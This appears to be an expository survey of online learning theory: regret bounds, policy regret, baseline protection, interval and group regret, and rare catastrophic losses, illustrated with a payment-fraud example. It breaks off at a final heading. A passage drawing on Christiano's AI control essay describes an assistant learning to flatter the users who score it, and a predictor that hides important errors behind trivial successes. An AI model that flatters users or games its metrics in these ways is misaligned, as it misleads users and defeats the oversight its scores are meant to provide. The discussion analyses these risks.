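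An operator might want both sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio. Andrew and colleagues argue that no algorithm can provide both, even with linear costs and only one number to choose, and even if the algorithm chooses at random. The existing methods they survey fit this pattern. Online gradient descent, which shifts its decision slightly after each round in the direction that would have reduced the cost, has regret of order √T but an unbounded competitive ratio. *Lazy Capacity Provisioning*, a method for data centres, has a ratio of 3, but its regret grows in proportion to T.

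Part of the conflict comes from when the algorithm sees the loss. Suppose the decision is a number x between 0 and 1, the loss in each round is either 100x or 100(1 − x), and moving across the whole range adds a penalty of 1. If the algorithm must choose x before it sees the loss, an opponent can always pick the function that gives it a loss of at least 50. A planner who knew the sequence would move to the end with zero loss each time, for a total of at most 1 per round. The algorithm's total is therefore at least 50 times the planner's, and replacing 100 with a larger number makes this ratio arbitrarily large, whatever the algorithm's regret.

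Competitive analysis usually avoids this by letting the algorithm see each cost before it responds. Andrew and colleagues argue that the conflict remains even then if regret includes switching costs. Their proof divides time into segments, each of which starts with the algorithm near 0 and costs that favour 1. If the algorithm stays near 0, it incurs many times the cost of moving, so its competitive ratio is poor. If it moves, the opponent reduces the cost of being at 0 to zero as soon as the algorithm's total cost slightly exceeds that of a fixed rule at 0. Each such segment leaves the algorithm with a small excess cost, and the total excess grows in proportion to T.

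This last argument covers only solutions with non-negative regret in every segment. It leaves out algorithms that fall slightly behind the fixed rule in most segments and make up for it in others. This omission matters because later work found algorithms with both properties in a related setting. *Beyond Online Balanced Descent* (2019) shows that the impossibility does not hold for strongly convex costs, which curve upwards at least as fast as some quadratic function.

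Where the two guarantees conflict, an operator can trade one for the other. Andrew and colleagues give a randomized algorithm for one-dimensional decisions that can achieve regret of order √T over T rounds if the operator accepts a competitive ratio of the same order. Over 10,000 rounds, the ratio is around 100, ignoring constants. The same algorithm can instead keep the ratio constant and make regret an arbitrarily small fraction of T, but then average regret no longer goes to zero.

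### Protecting a trusted baseline

An operator who replaces a working system with a learner may care less about matching the best of many rules than about doing no worse than the old system, which is called the trusted baseline. Hedge offers some protection, because its bound against the best detector in the class also holds against every other detector in the class. If the current detector is in the class, the service will lose at most 107 units more over 10,000 rounds than if it had kept that detector. But this limit grows with √T, and an operator might hope for one that stays constant.

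Even-Dar and colleagues show that neither Hedge nor any other algorithm with the usual guarantee can provide this. Their baseline is the average of all the experts, which corresponds to picking an expert uniformly at random in every round. Even with only two experts, any algorithm whose regret to the best expert is of order √T must, in the worst case, also have regret of order √T to the average.

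The alternating payments from earlier illustrate the problem, since Hedge makes about 29 more errors on them than the average of the two constant rules. If we add the average to the class as a third expert and retune Hedge for three experts, Hedge still makes about 25 more errors than the average, because its weights on the two constant rules keep shifting in the wrong direction.

For algorithms whose probabilities depend only on the difference between two experts' totals, which include Hedge, Even-Dar and colleagues prove that the two regrets multiplied together must be at least of order T. Their argument compares two sequences:

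- In one, the first expert is right in every round. An algorithm that starts by giving it a probability of at most one half, and takes ρ rounds to raise this to two thirds, has regret of at least ρ/3.
- Somewhere along the way, the probability must rise by at least 1/(6ρ) in a single round. The other sequence leads the algorithm to that point and then alternates between the experts, so that it takes this step up and down again and again. It loses at least 1/(6ρ) to the average in each pair of rounds.

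A learner that adapts more slowly therefore loses more on a consistent sequence but less on an alternating one, and lowering Hedge's learning rate makes it adapt more slowly. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, a learning rate of 0.001 keeps Hedge's regret against the experts' average to at most 10 units, but the bound on its regret against the best expert is about 3,300.

*Phased Aggression*, an algorithm from the same paper, does much better. It mixes the baseline with an ordinary no-regret learner whose regret is at most R, and initially gives the learner a probability of only 1/R. Whenever the best expert gets 2R units ahead of the baseline within a phase, the algorithm begins a new phase by doubling the learner's probability and restarting the learner.

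In a phase where the learner has probability q, the mixture can lose at most qR units to the baseline, since only the learner's share can lose anything. A phase ends only when the best expert has gained 2R on the baseline. The learner is within R of the best expert, so the mixture has then gained at least qR. Because q doubles with each phase, these minimum gains are 1, 2, 4 and so on, and their sum after any number of phases is one unit less than the most the mixture can lose in the next. Regret to the baseline is therefore at most 1 unit, however long the process runs. Regret to the best expert is at most 2R(log₂ R + 1).

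The guarantee allows only one baseline, which can be a single detector or any fixed mixture of detectors. An algorithm that stayed within a constant of each of two detectors would also stay within a constant of the better one, and no algorithm can do this when coin tosses determine the losses. With ordinary exponential weights, an operator could keep regret to the baseline within a constant only by giving the baseline so much starting weight, and using such a low learning rate, that regret to the other experts would grow in proportion to T.

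The protection weakens the bound on regret to the best detector, especially over short periods. With ten detectors and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's R is 107, but the bound with protection is about 1,660 units, or 16.6 points per round. After a million rounds, it is about 2.4 points per round. An operator who adopts the scheme can expect almost no harm relative to the current system from the start, but may have to wait a long time for a useful guarantee of improvement.

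Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010), in *Prediction strategies without loss*, found the best possible trade-off, up to constant factors, between regret to the best expert and loss to the baseline. For a parameter Z below 1/e, their algorithm has regret of order √(T ln(N/Z)) to the best expert and a loss of order Z√T to the baseline. An operator can bring the loss to the baseline close to zero by making Z very small, and regret to the best expert grows only slightly. The algorithm gives more weight to recent rounds than to old ones. The paper also shows that, for predicting bits, a rule that uses only the undiscounted difference between past zeros and ones cannot keep the loss this small.

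With the constants in the two papers, the theoretical improvement does not help over runs of ordinary length. For two constant predictions over a million rounds, both methods can keep regret to the average within one error. Phased Aggression's limit on regret to the better prediction is then about 12,000 errors, and the newer algorithm's is about 18,000. Either algorithm may do better than its proof guarantees.

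The same technique eases the conflict between regret and the competitive ratio. Daniely and Mansour's *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) uses an algorithm with a known competitive ratio as the protected baseline and extends Kapralov and Panigrahy's method to include switching costs. The combined algorithm keeps the baseline's competitive ratio and also has low regret over every interval of time. This result covers finite-state systems that see each loss before responding.

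One example is a computer that can keep only 100 pages of memory in a fast cache. A standard randomized algorithm has a competitive ratio of about 10.4, so it may fetch up to about ten times as many pages as an optimal plan. Adding the regret guarantee means that, over long enough intervals, the algorithm also does almost as well as the best fixed choice of 100 pages. This is useful when the same pages remain popular, and the competitive ratio still applies when they do not.

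All of these baseline guarantees need full feedback. Under bandit feedback, a service can learn whether another detector is better only by using it, and the added loss from trying a worse one exceeds what a constant regret bound allows. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2015 result by Tor Lattimore that, in this setting, an algorithm cannot have both constant regret to a single baseline action and sublinear regret to all the others.

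Müller and colleagues show that protection is possible if the baseline gives every action at least some probability δ. Regret to the baseline is then at most 1, and regret to the best action is on the order of √T / δ, up to logarithmic factors. Their motivation was games such as rock-paper-scissors, where playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average. Their algorithm exploits an opponent who plays badly while risking only a constant amount.

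For the payment service, the condition requires the trusted system to already try every detector occasionally. If it uses one detector 91 per cent of the time and each of the other nine 1 per cent, δ is 0.01. The regret bound for the learner inside the algorithm is (1/δ)√(2T ln K) for K actions, which is about 21,500 units over 10,000 rounds. The service would be safe relative to its current practice, but the theorem would not guarantee any improvement within 27 years.

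## When the environment reacts to the learner

Regret compares the payment service with each detector on the contested payments that arrived while the service was making its own choices. Fraudsters design payments to get past the screening they face. If the service had used its fourth detector every day for a year, different payments would have arrived, and that detector's recorded losses may be a poor guide to its losses on them.

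*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the classical model of online learning as stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff. Hedge's inequality holds without this assumption, but the assumption is needed to interpret the best-in-class loss as what the learner would have lost by following the best rule. In a reactive environment, where later losses depend on the learner's earlier decisions, these two losses can be very different.

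### Defection against tit-for-tat

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a learner plays 1,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Since the game counts gains instead of losses, regret is the total for the best fixed move minus the learner's total.

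| Learner's behaviour | Points earned | Best fixed move on the recorded sequence | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1,004 | 1,004 (defect) | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 3,000 | 5,000 (defect) | 2,000 |

Against tit-for-tat, the defector gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999. The opponent's record is one cooperation followed by 999 defections, and cooperating against that record would have earned only 3 points in total. The defector therefore has zero regret, although a learner that actually cooperated throughout would have earned 3,000. The cooperator's opponent cooperates in every round, and defecting against that record would have earned 5,000, though no learner could earn that against tit-for-tat.

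Hedge learns to defect because defecting earns at least 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does in a round. The weight on defection therefore grows relative to the weight on cooperation in every round. With payoffs rescaled to losses between 0 and 1 and the learning rate set for two moves and 1,000 rounds, Hedge's probability of cooperating falls below 1 per cent within 310 rounds. No-regret learners in general have this problem, since a learner that kept cooperating would have a regret of 2 points per round.

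de Farias and Megiddo (2003), in *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?*, noted that earlier experts algorithms end in mutual defection in this game, and presented one that can induce cooperation. The same thing happens when both players are no-regret learners. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that their average play can then only approach mutual defection, because defecting is always better in a single round. Two tit-for-tat players would earn three times as much, but each would have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

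### Policy regret

To define a benchmark that includes the environment's reaction, write ℓ(t; x(1), …, x(t)) for the loss in round t after the choices x(1) to x(t). Ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with

min over y of the sum over t of ℓ(t; x(1), …, x(t−1), y).

In each round, this benchmark replaces only the latest choice with y and keeps the learner's real history before it. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* describes this as the loss in a peculiar situation in which the adversary reacts to the learner's original choices while the learner secretly makes other ones. Policy regret replaces the whole history:

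policy regret = learner's total loss − min over y of the sum over t of ℓ(t; y, …, y).

If losses depend only on the current choice, the two kinds of regret are equal. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting has a policy regret of 1,996 points and always cooperating has none.

A learner can reduce its ordinary regret by lowering its own loss or by raising the losses of its comparators. The 2012 paper describes an algorithm that does the second as merely learning how to make its competitors look bad. Its example is an action that always causes the environment to assign a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. In the payment service, this might be using a detector that reveals enough about the service's data to let fraudsters defeat all ten detectors the next day. If the service used that detector every day, it and every comparator would lose 1 unit per day from the second day on, so its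 regret would never exceed 1 unit.

Policy regret removes this loophole, but no learner can keep it low in every environment. The paper's proof constructs a bad environment for any given learner:

1. Choose an action y that the learner takes in the first round with some positive probability p.
2. Set the loss in the first round to 0 for every action.
3. In every later round, set the loss of every action to 1 if the learner's first action was y, and to 0 otherwise.

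After the first round, all actions have the same loss in each round, so ordinary regret is zero and the learner cannot undo the effect of its first choice. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), whereas repeating any action other than y would have incurred no loss. Policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T. With ten detectors, the learner must choose at least one of them with a probability of 10 per cent or more in the first round, so this construction can force an expected policy regret of about 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds.

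Less drastic reactions can also defeat a particular algorithm. EXP3 is the standard adaptation of Hedge to bandit feedback. An opponent who can reproduce EXP3's calculations could set each action's loss equal to the probability EXP3 gives it. According to the 2012 paper, EXP3's probabilities then become equal, so with ten actions it loses about 0.1 per round indefinitely. If a learner always took the same action instead, its average loss would approach zero, because the opponent's copy of EXP3 would give that action less and less probability.

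### Holding each choice for longer

Against tit-for-tat, a learner can discover the benefit of cooperation by trying each move for several rounds before judging it. Suppose it keeps each move for ten rounds. A batch of cooperation earns 3 points per round after another batch of cooperation, and 2.7 after a batch of defection, because the first round earns nothing. A batch of defection earns 1.4 points per round after cooperation and 1 after defection, so cooperation looks better whichever move came before.

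*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* turns this idea into a general method called mini-batching. The method divides the T rounds into batches of length τ, and an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses one action per batch. The learner repeats that action for the whole batch and feeds only its average loss back to the algorithm, which treats the batch as a single round.

The method requires the environment to have bounded memory, so that the loss in any round depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. If each batch is longer than m, only its first m rounds can still depend on earlier batches. From then on, losses are exactly what they would have been if the learner had taken the same action from the start. When the algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), policy regret is then at most

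τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret over the batches, multiplied by their length. The second allows for a difference of up to 1 unit in each of the first m rounds of every batch, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end. Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn, which increases the first. For an algorithm with regret of order √T, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret is of order T^(2/3).

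Average policy regret thus approaches zero, but slowly. Halving the per-round bound takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times for ordinary regret. With mini-batched EXP3, ten detectors and a memory of one day, the bound is about 50 percentage points per round after 10,000 rounds and about 11 after a million. Against tit-for-tat, the same method guarantees an average payoff of about 2.8 points per round over a million rounds.

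The 2012 paper left open whether another method could achieve a better rate. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate under bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that an environment with bounded memory can force regret of the same order even under full feedback. However, if the environment reacts only by imposing a fixed penalty for changing actions, full feedback restores the √T rate.

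Bounded memory is a stronger condition than it may seem. An opponent in the prisoner's dilemma might look back only one round, cooperating if both players cooperated in that round and defecting otherwise. After a single defection by the learner, this opponent defects forever, because in every later round its own previous move was a defection. A mini-batched learner that starts with a batch of defection, as EXP3 does half the time, can earn at most 1,004 points over 1,000 rounds instead of 3,000. Liu and colleagues identify the general problem that players can use their own actions to carry information forward, so one early move can affect play long after the nominal memory has passed.

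Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of the past fades exponentially. If the last L rounds are held fixed, changing the earlier ones can multiply or divide the probability of any move by at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is a constant below 1. This rules out the unforgiving opponent, because a player who ever cooperates must always have some chance of cooperating. It also rules out exact tit-for-tat, though not a version that sometimes errs. Under this condition, they prove guarantees against comparators that respond to the history of play. The efficient algorithm for a simplified form of their measure requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. The entire past can then change the probability of any of an opponent's moves by a factor of at most 8/7, which excludes most strong reactions.

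*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) also limits how strongly the environment may react, rather than how far back its memory reaches. It aims to cover environments that drift in response to the learner but do not punish it.

### When low regret and low policy regret conflict

A learner that cannot know whether its environment reacts might try to keep both kinds of regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, argue that this is sometimes impossible, even when the environment's memory covers only two past actions. A slightly modified version of their example has two actions, A and B, and these payoffs:

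- If the last two actions were the same, repeating that action earns 0.6 and switching earns 1.
- If the last two actions were different, either action earns 0.

Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always plays A earns about 6,000, the most any learner can earn. But on its recorded sequence, B would have earned 1 in each round, so its regret is about 4,000. A learner that alternates between A and B earns almost nothing. Always playing A or always playing B would also have earned almost nothing on its recorded sequence, so its regret is close to zero, while its policy regret is close to 6,000. Any learner that approaches the best total must nearly always repeat its last action, and one of the two constant actions would then have earned at least 0.8 per round on its recorded sequence.

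Arora and colleagues set the payoff for repeating an action at 0.5. At that value, a learner that repeatedly plays A, A, B, B avoids the conflict, because it also averages 0.5 and scores higher than either constant action would on the recorded payoffs. Their conclusion holds if the payoff for repeating is instead strictly between 0.5 and 1.

The conflict need not arise when the other player is pursuing its own payoff. Arora and colleagues call an algorithm stable if changing the opponent's last m moves would change the algorithm's action probabilities by only a small total amount over the whole game. Hedge and EXP3 are both stable. If both players use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret, at least when policy regret counts reactions over the last m rounds. But low policy regret does not imply a good outcome. Two Hedge learners in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting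 and earn about 1 point per round each. Neither would gain by cooperating alone, since the other would still defect.

### Learning how an opponent reacts

Better rates are possible if the opponent's way of reacting stays the same, because the learner can then learn it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies a learner that plays a series of episodes in a changing situation that neither side fully observes. The learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the opponent's response depends on the learner's last m policies.

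Arora's algorithm keeps a set of models of how the world works and how the opponent responds, all of which fit the data so far. It adopts the policy with the highest predicted payoff under any of these models and uses it for a long stretch of episodes, which gives the opponent time to settle into its response, as mini-batches do. It stops early if the data contradict the model behind the policy, so that the learner doesn't follow a false model for long.

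The resulting policy regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. Arora also proves a matching lower bound, which applies even when the opponent has no memory. The √T rate is consistent with the T^(2/3) limit because that limit applies when losses can change arbitrarily over time, whereas here one fixed rule produces all of the opponent's responses. The rule must also be smooth, so that similar policies lead to similar responses, and the learner's observations must reveal enough about the hidden situation. Arora names self-driving cars among human drivers, trading algorithms and defence against cyberattacks as settings where opponents adapt. An attacker who invents a new response each month would violate the fixed-rule assumption.

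### Selling to a no-regret buyer

An opponent who knows the learner's algorithm can exploit it without reacting to what the learner does. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose bids come from a learning algorithm. Suppose the item is worth ¼ to the buyer in half of the rounds, ½ in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The average value is ½, but a seller who always charges the same price can earn at most ¼ per round, or 3,000 over 12,000 rounds.

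Instead, the seller lets the buyer bid either 0, which gets nothing, or 1, which gets the item. The item is free for the first 6,000 rounds and costs 1 for the remaining 6,000. The buyer learns separately for each value, and in each case nearly always makes the bid that has brought the higher total so far:

- When the item is worth 1, bidding 1 never loses anything, so the buyer always buys.
- When it is worth ½, the buyer gains ½ per purchase in the first half and loses ½ per purchase in the second. The running total stays above zero until the very end, so the buyer keeps buying.
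- When it is worth ¼, each purchase gains ¼ in the first half and then loses ¾. The total reaches zero after round 8,000, and the buyer stops.

The seller earns 2,000 between rounds 6,000 and 8,000, when the buyer buys every time, and another 2,000 after that, when the buyer buys half the time. The total of 4,000 is a third more than the best fixed price would earn. With more bidding options, the seller can take almost the buyer's entire value, which is 6,000 in this example. The same auction works for any distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know the distribution.

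Braverman and colleagues prove this for all mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. The class includes standard versions of Hedge and EXP3. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several such buyers. If the buyer never bids more than the item is worth, the seller's advantage shrinks but does not disappear. In the example, the seller then earns 3,500 by using a different auction.

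The buyer has no regret at any value. At a value of ½, its gains and losses cancel out, so it ends up where it would have been had it never bid. Stopping when the price rose would have kept a gain of 750, but regret compares the buyer only with fixed bids, and no fixed bid does this. Policy regret also misses this gain. The seller sets all prices before the first round, so they would have been the same whatever the buyer did, and policy regret equals ordinary regret.

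A larger comparator class helps. Braverman and colleagues construct a learner that also has no regret relative to how it behaved when its value was lower. At a value of ½, copying its behaviour at ¼ would have stopped it after round 8,000 with a gain of 500, so this learner would not keep buying until the end. Against such a buyer, no seller can earn more than the best fixed price would bring, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. The construction resembles those for swap regret. Sellers that learn can similarly be manipulated into charging high prices.

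Real bidders may be exposed to this. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertising auctions on Bing, which found that most bidders' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning for some value per click. This finding makes the assumption that buyers use no-regret learning plausible, but it does not show that any search engine exploits them.

### Two readings of a guarantee

In all these examples, the learner would do better if it accounted for its influence on others. But when people assign the learner's score, its designers may want it to ignore that influence. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two guarantees in *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital. In his setting, an agent receives an input each round, chooses an output and then learns a payoff function that scores every possible output. A human user might supply this function,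 and the agent's choice may have affected the user's judgement.

Under the first guarantee, the agent does almost as well as the best algorithm in the comparator class for any fixed sequence of inputs and payoff functions. The second guarantee instead holds fixed how each payoff function depends on the agent's output. Christiano writes that guarantees of the first kind are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful for controlling AI systems.

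Suppose an assistant can give an honest answer or a flattering one. A user who has just read an honest answer would score another honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5. After reading flattery, the same user would score an honest answer 0.4 and a flattering one 0.9. Under the first guarantee, an assistant that is always honest has no regret, because honesty scores higher on the functions it receives. Under the second, it has a regret of 0.2 per round, because constant flattery would score 0.9 instead of 0.7, so the assistant must learn to flatter to meet that guarantee.

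But the assistant that always flatters also has no regret under the first guarantee, because a user who has just read flattery scores it above honesty. The guarantee therefore allows honesty but doesn't require it. Hedge, starting with equal probabilities, would tend to drift towards flattery here, because the flattering answer averages 0.7 over the two kinds of rounds and the honest one 0.55. Honesty would have the advantage only if the initial probability of flattery were below about 29 per cent. A developer who wants to prevent such influence needs more than the first guarantee, for example scores from someone who has not read the assistant's answer.

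### Recommenders and other deployed systems

Services that recommend videos or films have this problem because what they show can change what their users want. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) models this feedback loop by making the loss from recommending a genre depend on how often the service has shown it recently. The paper works out what a learner could achieve if the effect took this form. It cites earlier work for the claim that recommendations change tastes, and does not measure by how much.

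One of its examples shows that even policy regret can be too lenient. Suppose there are two genres and a user dislikes seeing the same one two days in a row. Showing one genre every day for 10,000 days loses 9,999 units, one for each repeat. Policy regret is zero because always showing the other genre would have lost just as much, yet alternating between the two would have lost nothing. Ordinary regret, by the paper's own definition, is 9,999, because on each recorded day after the first, the other genre would have lost nothing. Malik and colleagues mistakenly give it as zero.

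A stricter benchmark is the best possible sequence of recommendations, taking into account how the user would react to it. With ten genres and a memory of seven days, there are ten million possible recent histories, too many to try one by one. In the model, however, the loss depends only on the genre and how many times it appeared in the last seven days, which leaves 70 numbers to learn. Malik and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against the best sequence is of order mK√T for K genres and a memory of m days, up to logarithmic factors. The result depends on users forgetting what they saw more than m days ago, so it does not cover recommendations that permanently change someone's tastes.

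A system can also change its own comparators. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2017) considers experts that are learners but receive feedback only when the central system selects them. Its example is a website that chooses among coupon marketplaces, each learning what to offer. The payment service would be in the same position if its detectors kept training, but only on the days it used them. A detector that seemed poor after a week might have become the best if the service had used it every day.

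Singla and colleagues prove that no central system can guarantee low regret against always using the best expert without some coordination with the experts. This holds even if the losses do not react to the system's choices and each expert is a no-regret learner. A guarantee becomes possible if the central system can withhold feedback from the selected expert in some rounds. If the experts have average regret of order 1/√T after T rounds of training, the central system's total regret is of order T^(2/3), the same rate as for mini-batches.

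## Rare, late and concentrated failures

A regret bound limits the learner's total loss over a period, but it doesn't limit when that loss occurs. Suppose the payment service screens a million payments, one per round, with its ten detectors. Hedge's bound then guarantees that, on average, the service makes at most about 1,073 more errors than the best detector. If these extra errors were spread evenly, there would be about one per thousand payments. But the bound also holds if they all come in a row on one afternoon, or if they include every payment from a group of 1,000 customers who each pay once.

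### Regret over every time interval

Much longer runs of errors are possible, because the bound limits only errors beyond those of the best fixed detector. Suppose one detector classifies the first 500,000 payments correctly and the other 500,000 wrongly, a second does the opposite, and the other eight are always wrong. Hedge soon puts almost all its probability on the first detector. After the reversal, that detector's lead over the second shrinks by only one error per payment, so the probability of using the second stays below 1 per cent until about 1,070 payments before the end. Hedge makes about 500,375 errors, nearly all in the second half. The best detector makes 500,000, so regret is only about 375.

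Measuring regret over shorter periods exposes this failure. Interval regret, also known as adaptive regret, is the learner's loss over any given stretch of rounds minus the loss of whichever detector does best in that stretch. In the example, it is close to 500,000 for the second half.

*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) studies two ways to keep interval regret low. One adds imaginary experts, each of which stays inactive until some round and then copies one detector. The other starts a new copy of the learner in every round and combines the copies. Both are the same algorithm as Fixed Share, Herbster and Warmuth's method of redistributing a little weight among the detectors after each round. The paper proves that no algorithm can beat Fixed Share's worst case for logarithmic loss.

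Hoeffding's lemma, which appeared in the proof for Hedge, converts this result to losses between 0 and 1. With a learning rate set for intervals of τ rounds, regret over every such interval is at most

√(τ(ln N + ln T) / 2).

For any 1,000 consecutive payments out of a million, the bound is about 90 errors. A Hedge learner started at the right moment would have a bound of 34. The ln T term makes the first bound larger because that moment isn't known in advance. In the example, the service would make about 40 errors after the reversal before switching detectors.

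Fast recovery weakens the guarantee for the whole period. It requires a learning rate of about 0.36 instead of 0.0043, which raises the limit on regret over all one million payments from 1,073 to about 45,000.

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) bounds regret over intervals of every length at once. Its method divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, runs a copy of an ordinary learner in each block, and gives more weight to copies that have done well. After a million rounds, 20 copies are running. Regret over τ rounds is of order √τ, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the elapsed time. But the constants in the proof are so large that, near the end of a million rounds, the bound rules out nothing for intervals shorter than several hundred thousand rounds. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*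 (2026) shows that learners of this kind also have low regret when older rounds count for less.

Daniely and colleagues prove that such guarantees are impossible under bandit feedback, where the service observes only the loss of the detector it uses. For any positive ε, no learner can then keep regret on every interval of length τ to the order of τ^(1−ε), even allowing for logarithmic factors.

Full feedback does not protect very short intervals either. In a run of a million rounds, the formula above gives any interval of eight rounds or fewer a limit larger than its length, so every decision in that interval could be wrong.

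### Regret within groups

Errors can also be concentrated among certain people. Suppose 1,000 of the million payments come from customers with an unusual type of account. Detector A misjudges all 1,000 of these and 80,000 of the others. Detector B judges all 1,000 correctly but misjudges 90,000 of the others, and the remaining eight detectors are always wrong. Hedge settles on A because it makes the fewest errors overall. If the 1,000 payments are spread evenly through the period, Hedge misjudges about 980 of them, yet its overall regret stays within the bound.

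A separate Hedge learner for this group would have a regret bound of √(1,000 × ln 10 / 2), or about 34 errors. Detector B makes no errors on the group, so the service would misjudge at most 34 of the 1,000 on average. The overall regret bound would rise only slightly, from about 1,073 to about 1,106, which is the sum of the bounds for the group and for everyone else.

Overlapping groups are harder to protect. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide customers into as many as 1,024 combinations. If the payments are spread evenly and each combination has its own learner, the bounds for the half of customers who share one attribute add up to about 17,200 errors, compared with about 759 for a single learner covering that half.

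Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, largely avoid this problem. They make a copy of every detector for every group. Each copy is an expert that is "awake" only when a member of its group pays, and the learner chooses among the experts that are awake. Adamskiy and colleagues explain that an ordinary algorithm can handle sleeping experts if it assigns each sleeping expert the learner's own loss. The rounds in which an expert sleeps then add nothing to the difference between the learner's total loss and the expert's.

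The regret for a group with T(g) payments is of order √(T(g) ln N), where N now counts all the copies. Ten detectors and ten groups give 110 experts, including the ten that are always awake. This makes the bound about 43 per cent larger than with ten experts, ignoring constant factors. The operator can add groups later, but the service must be able to recognize their members. An unlisted group gets no guarantee of its own.

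The bounds are weaker if the service learns the truth only about payments it approves. For one of Blum and Lykouris's methods for this case, the bound is larger by a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 for a million payments. A group of 1,000 could then have several hundred excess errors.

The result also depends on measuring performance by the number of errors. Some fairness measures instead average two rates: the share of genuine payments that the service blocks and the share of fraudulent ones that it approves. Blum and Lykouris prove that, under this measure, it can be impossible to perform nearly as well on each of two overlapping groups as the best rule for that group. Suppose two groups share 100 payments, half of them fraudulent, that nobody can tell apart. The first group also has 900 obviously genuine payments, and the second has 900 obvious frauds. Blocking the shared payments gives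 the first group an average error rate of 2.6 per cent and the second 50 per cent. Approving them reverses the figures, and no mix of blocking and approving brings both groups below about 26 per cent.

### The largest possible loss

All these bounds assume that a single decision loses at most 1 unit. If losses can range from 0 to M, Hedge's bound becomes M√(T ln N / 2). Suppose one kind of failure, a disaster, is as bad as a million ordinary errors. After a million rounds, the bound equals the loss from 1,073 disasters. The bound per round would fall to one ordinary error only after about 1.15 trillion rounds, or more than 3,000 years at a million payments a day.

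The guarantee is much stronger if some detector never causes a disaster. If that detector makes 80,000 ordinary errors and the learner halves the weights of mistaken experts, Charikar's bound limits the learner's expected loss to the equivalent of about 4.7 disasters.

No method can guarantee zero disasters. Suppose there are ten detectors, and in each round one of those still safe, chosen at random, becomes unsafe and causes a disaster if used in that round or any later one. After nine rounds, one safe detector remains. The learner's best option in each round is to use a detector that has been safe so far, so its expected number of disasters is 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2, or about 1.9. Regret bounds are therefore most useful in low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions cannot do much harm.

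Often nobody knows the largest loss in advance. Some algorithms adapt to the losses that occur, and their regret bounds have two main terms. One is of order √(θT ln N), where θ is a limit on the average squared loss. The other is proportional to the largest loss that occurs, and researchers usually treat it as minor. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) show in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* that this second term can be the larger one when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small and a few are enormous.

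In one construction, each expert's loss in each round is √(NT) with probability 1/(NT) and otherwise 0. The average squared loss is 1, but over T rounds with N experts there is about a 63 per cent chance of at least one loss of √(NT). With ten detectors as the experts and a million rounds, that loss is about 3,162 units, while the first part of the bound is about 1,517, ignoring constant factors. With a million detectors, the loss is 1,000,000 and the first part of the bound is about 3,717.

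Moulin and colleagues give algorithms whose regret bounds have no largest-loss term. Their best worst-case bound is of order √(θT ln N), and the algorithm does not need to know θ. It does need full feedback, because adapting to an unknown θ is generally impossible under bandit feedback without further assumptions. The bound is on expected regret, which averages runs with an enormous loss together with runs without one.

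### Credit earned on trivial questions

A system can offset serious errors by doing unusually well on things that hardly matter. In his Arbital essay, Christiano considers a predictor that does at least as well overall as any strategy a person could follow. Suppose 10,000 of its predictions concern a trivial detail that people can only guess, with an even chance of being right, but that the system always gets right. It then makes 5,000 fewer errors on these predictions than a person would. It could wrongly answer 5,000 important questions that a person would have answered correctly and still have zero regret.

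Christiano considers such behaviour very unnatural, but an ordinary regret guarantee does not exclude it. He proposes adding simple modifications of the system itself to the comparator class. One modification might use the system's predictions for trivial details and human judgement for important questions. In the example, this modification would make 5,000 fewer errors than the system, so the system would have high regret. He also suggests comparing the system with every strategy that people could carry out if they could consult it.

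He calls this approach "unsatisfying", and it still allows as many errors as usual. With ten modifications and a million predictions, a bound of 1,073 would permit errors on 1,000 important questions. If the developers can mark those questions in advance, they can group them and use sleeping experts to get a much smaller bound. They cannot do this for questions whose importance becomes clear only later.

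### Regret that falls due after training

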